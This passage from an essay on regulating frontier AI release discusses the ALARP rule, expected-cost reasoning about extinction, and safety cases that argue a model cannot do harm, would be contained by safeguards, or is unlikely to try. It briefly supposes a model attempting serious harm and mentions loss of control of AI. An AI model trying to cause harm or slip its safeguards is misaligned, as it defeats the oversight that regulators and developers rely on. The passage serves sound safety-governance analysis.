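These are strong reasons not to let a calculated probability alone decide whether a company may release a model, but weaker reasons for the company not to publish that probability. Calling the risk "low" is also an estimate, and it depends on the same evidence.

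### ALARP and safety cases

The British ALARP rule requires a company to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Applying it takes less information than applying a fixed limit. For example, a company may be able to show that a new filter halves the number of successful attacks without knowing how many attacks there will be.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests that ALARP could also help with extinction, whose severity seems infinite. But the company would first have to give extinction a finite cost, because if the harm were infinite, no precaution would be grossly disproportionate and the company could never stop adding them. If extinction counts as eight billion deaths, cutting its probability by one in a million prevents 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, that is worth $80 billion, even before the extra weight that ALARP gives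 to safety. So the rule could be very demanding, and the company would still need a rough estimate of how much each precaution reduced the risk.

Another option is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. An AI company might argue that its model can't do serious harm, that safeguards would contain it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try.

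Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases have focused too much on tests at the time of release. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, they say, not because they passed a final test. They want developers to record how they dealt with each hazard, from the choice of training data onwards, and to keep updating the case while people use the model. Otherwise a safety case can become "paper safety", a document the company uses only to approve a decision it has already made.

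A safety case could include numerical limits where regulators can test them. In the bioweapon example, the company would have to show that its safeguards stop 95% of groups, and a regulator could hire experts to try to get past them. Koessler and colleagues would treat the estimate of overall risk more cautiously. If it exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests, or inform its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. That seems a reasonable way to use estimates of the risk of losing control of AI, since nobody yet has a test that can show whether a model meets a limit of one in a million.
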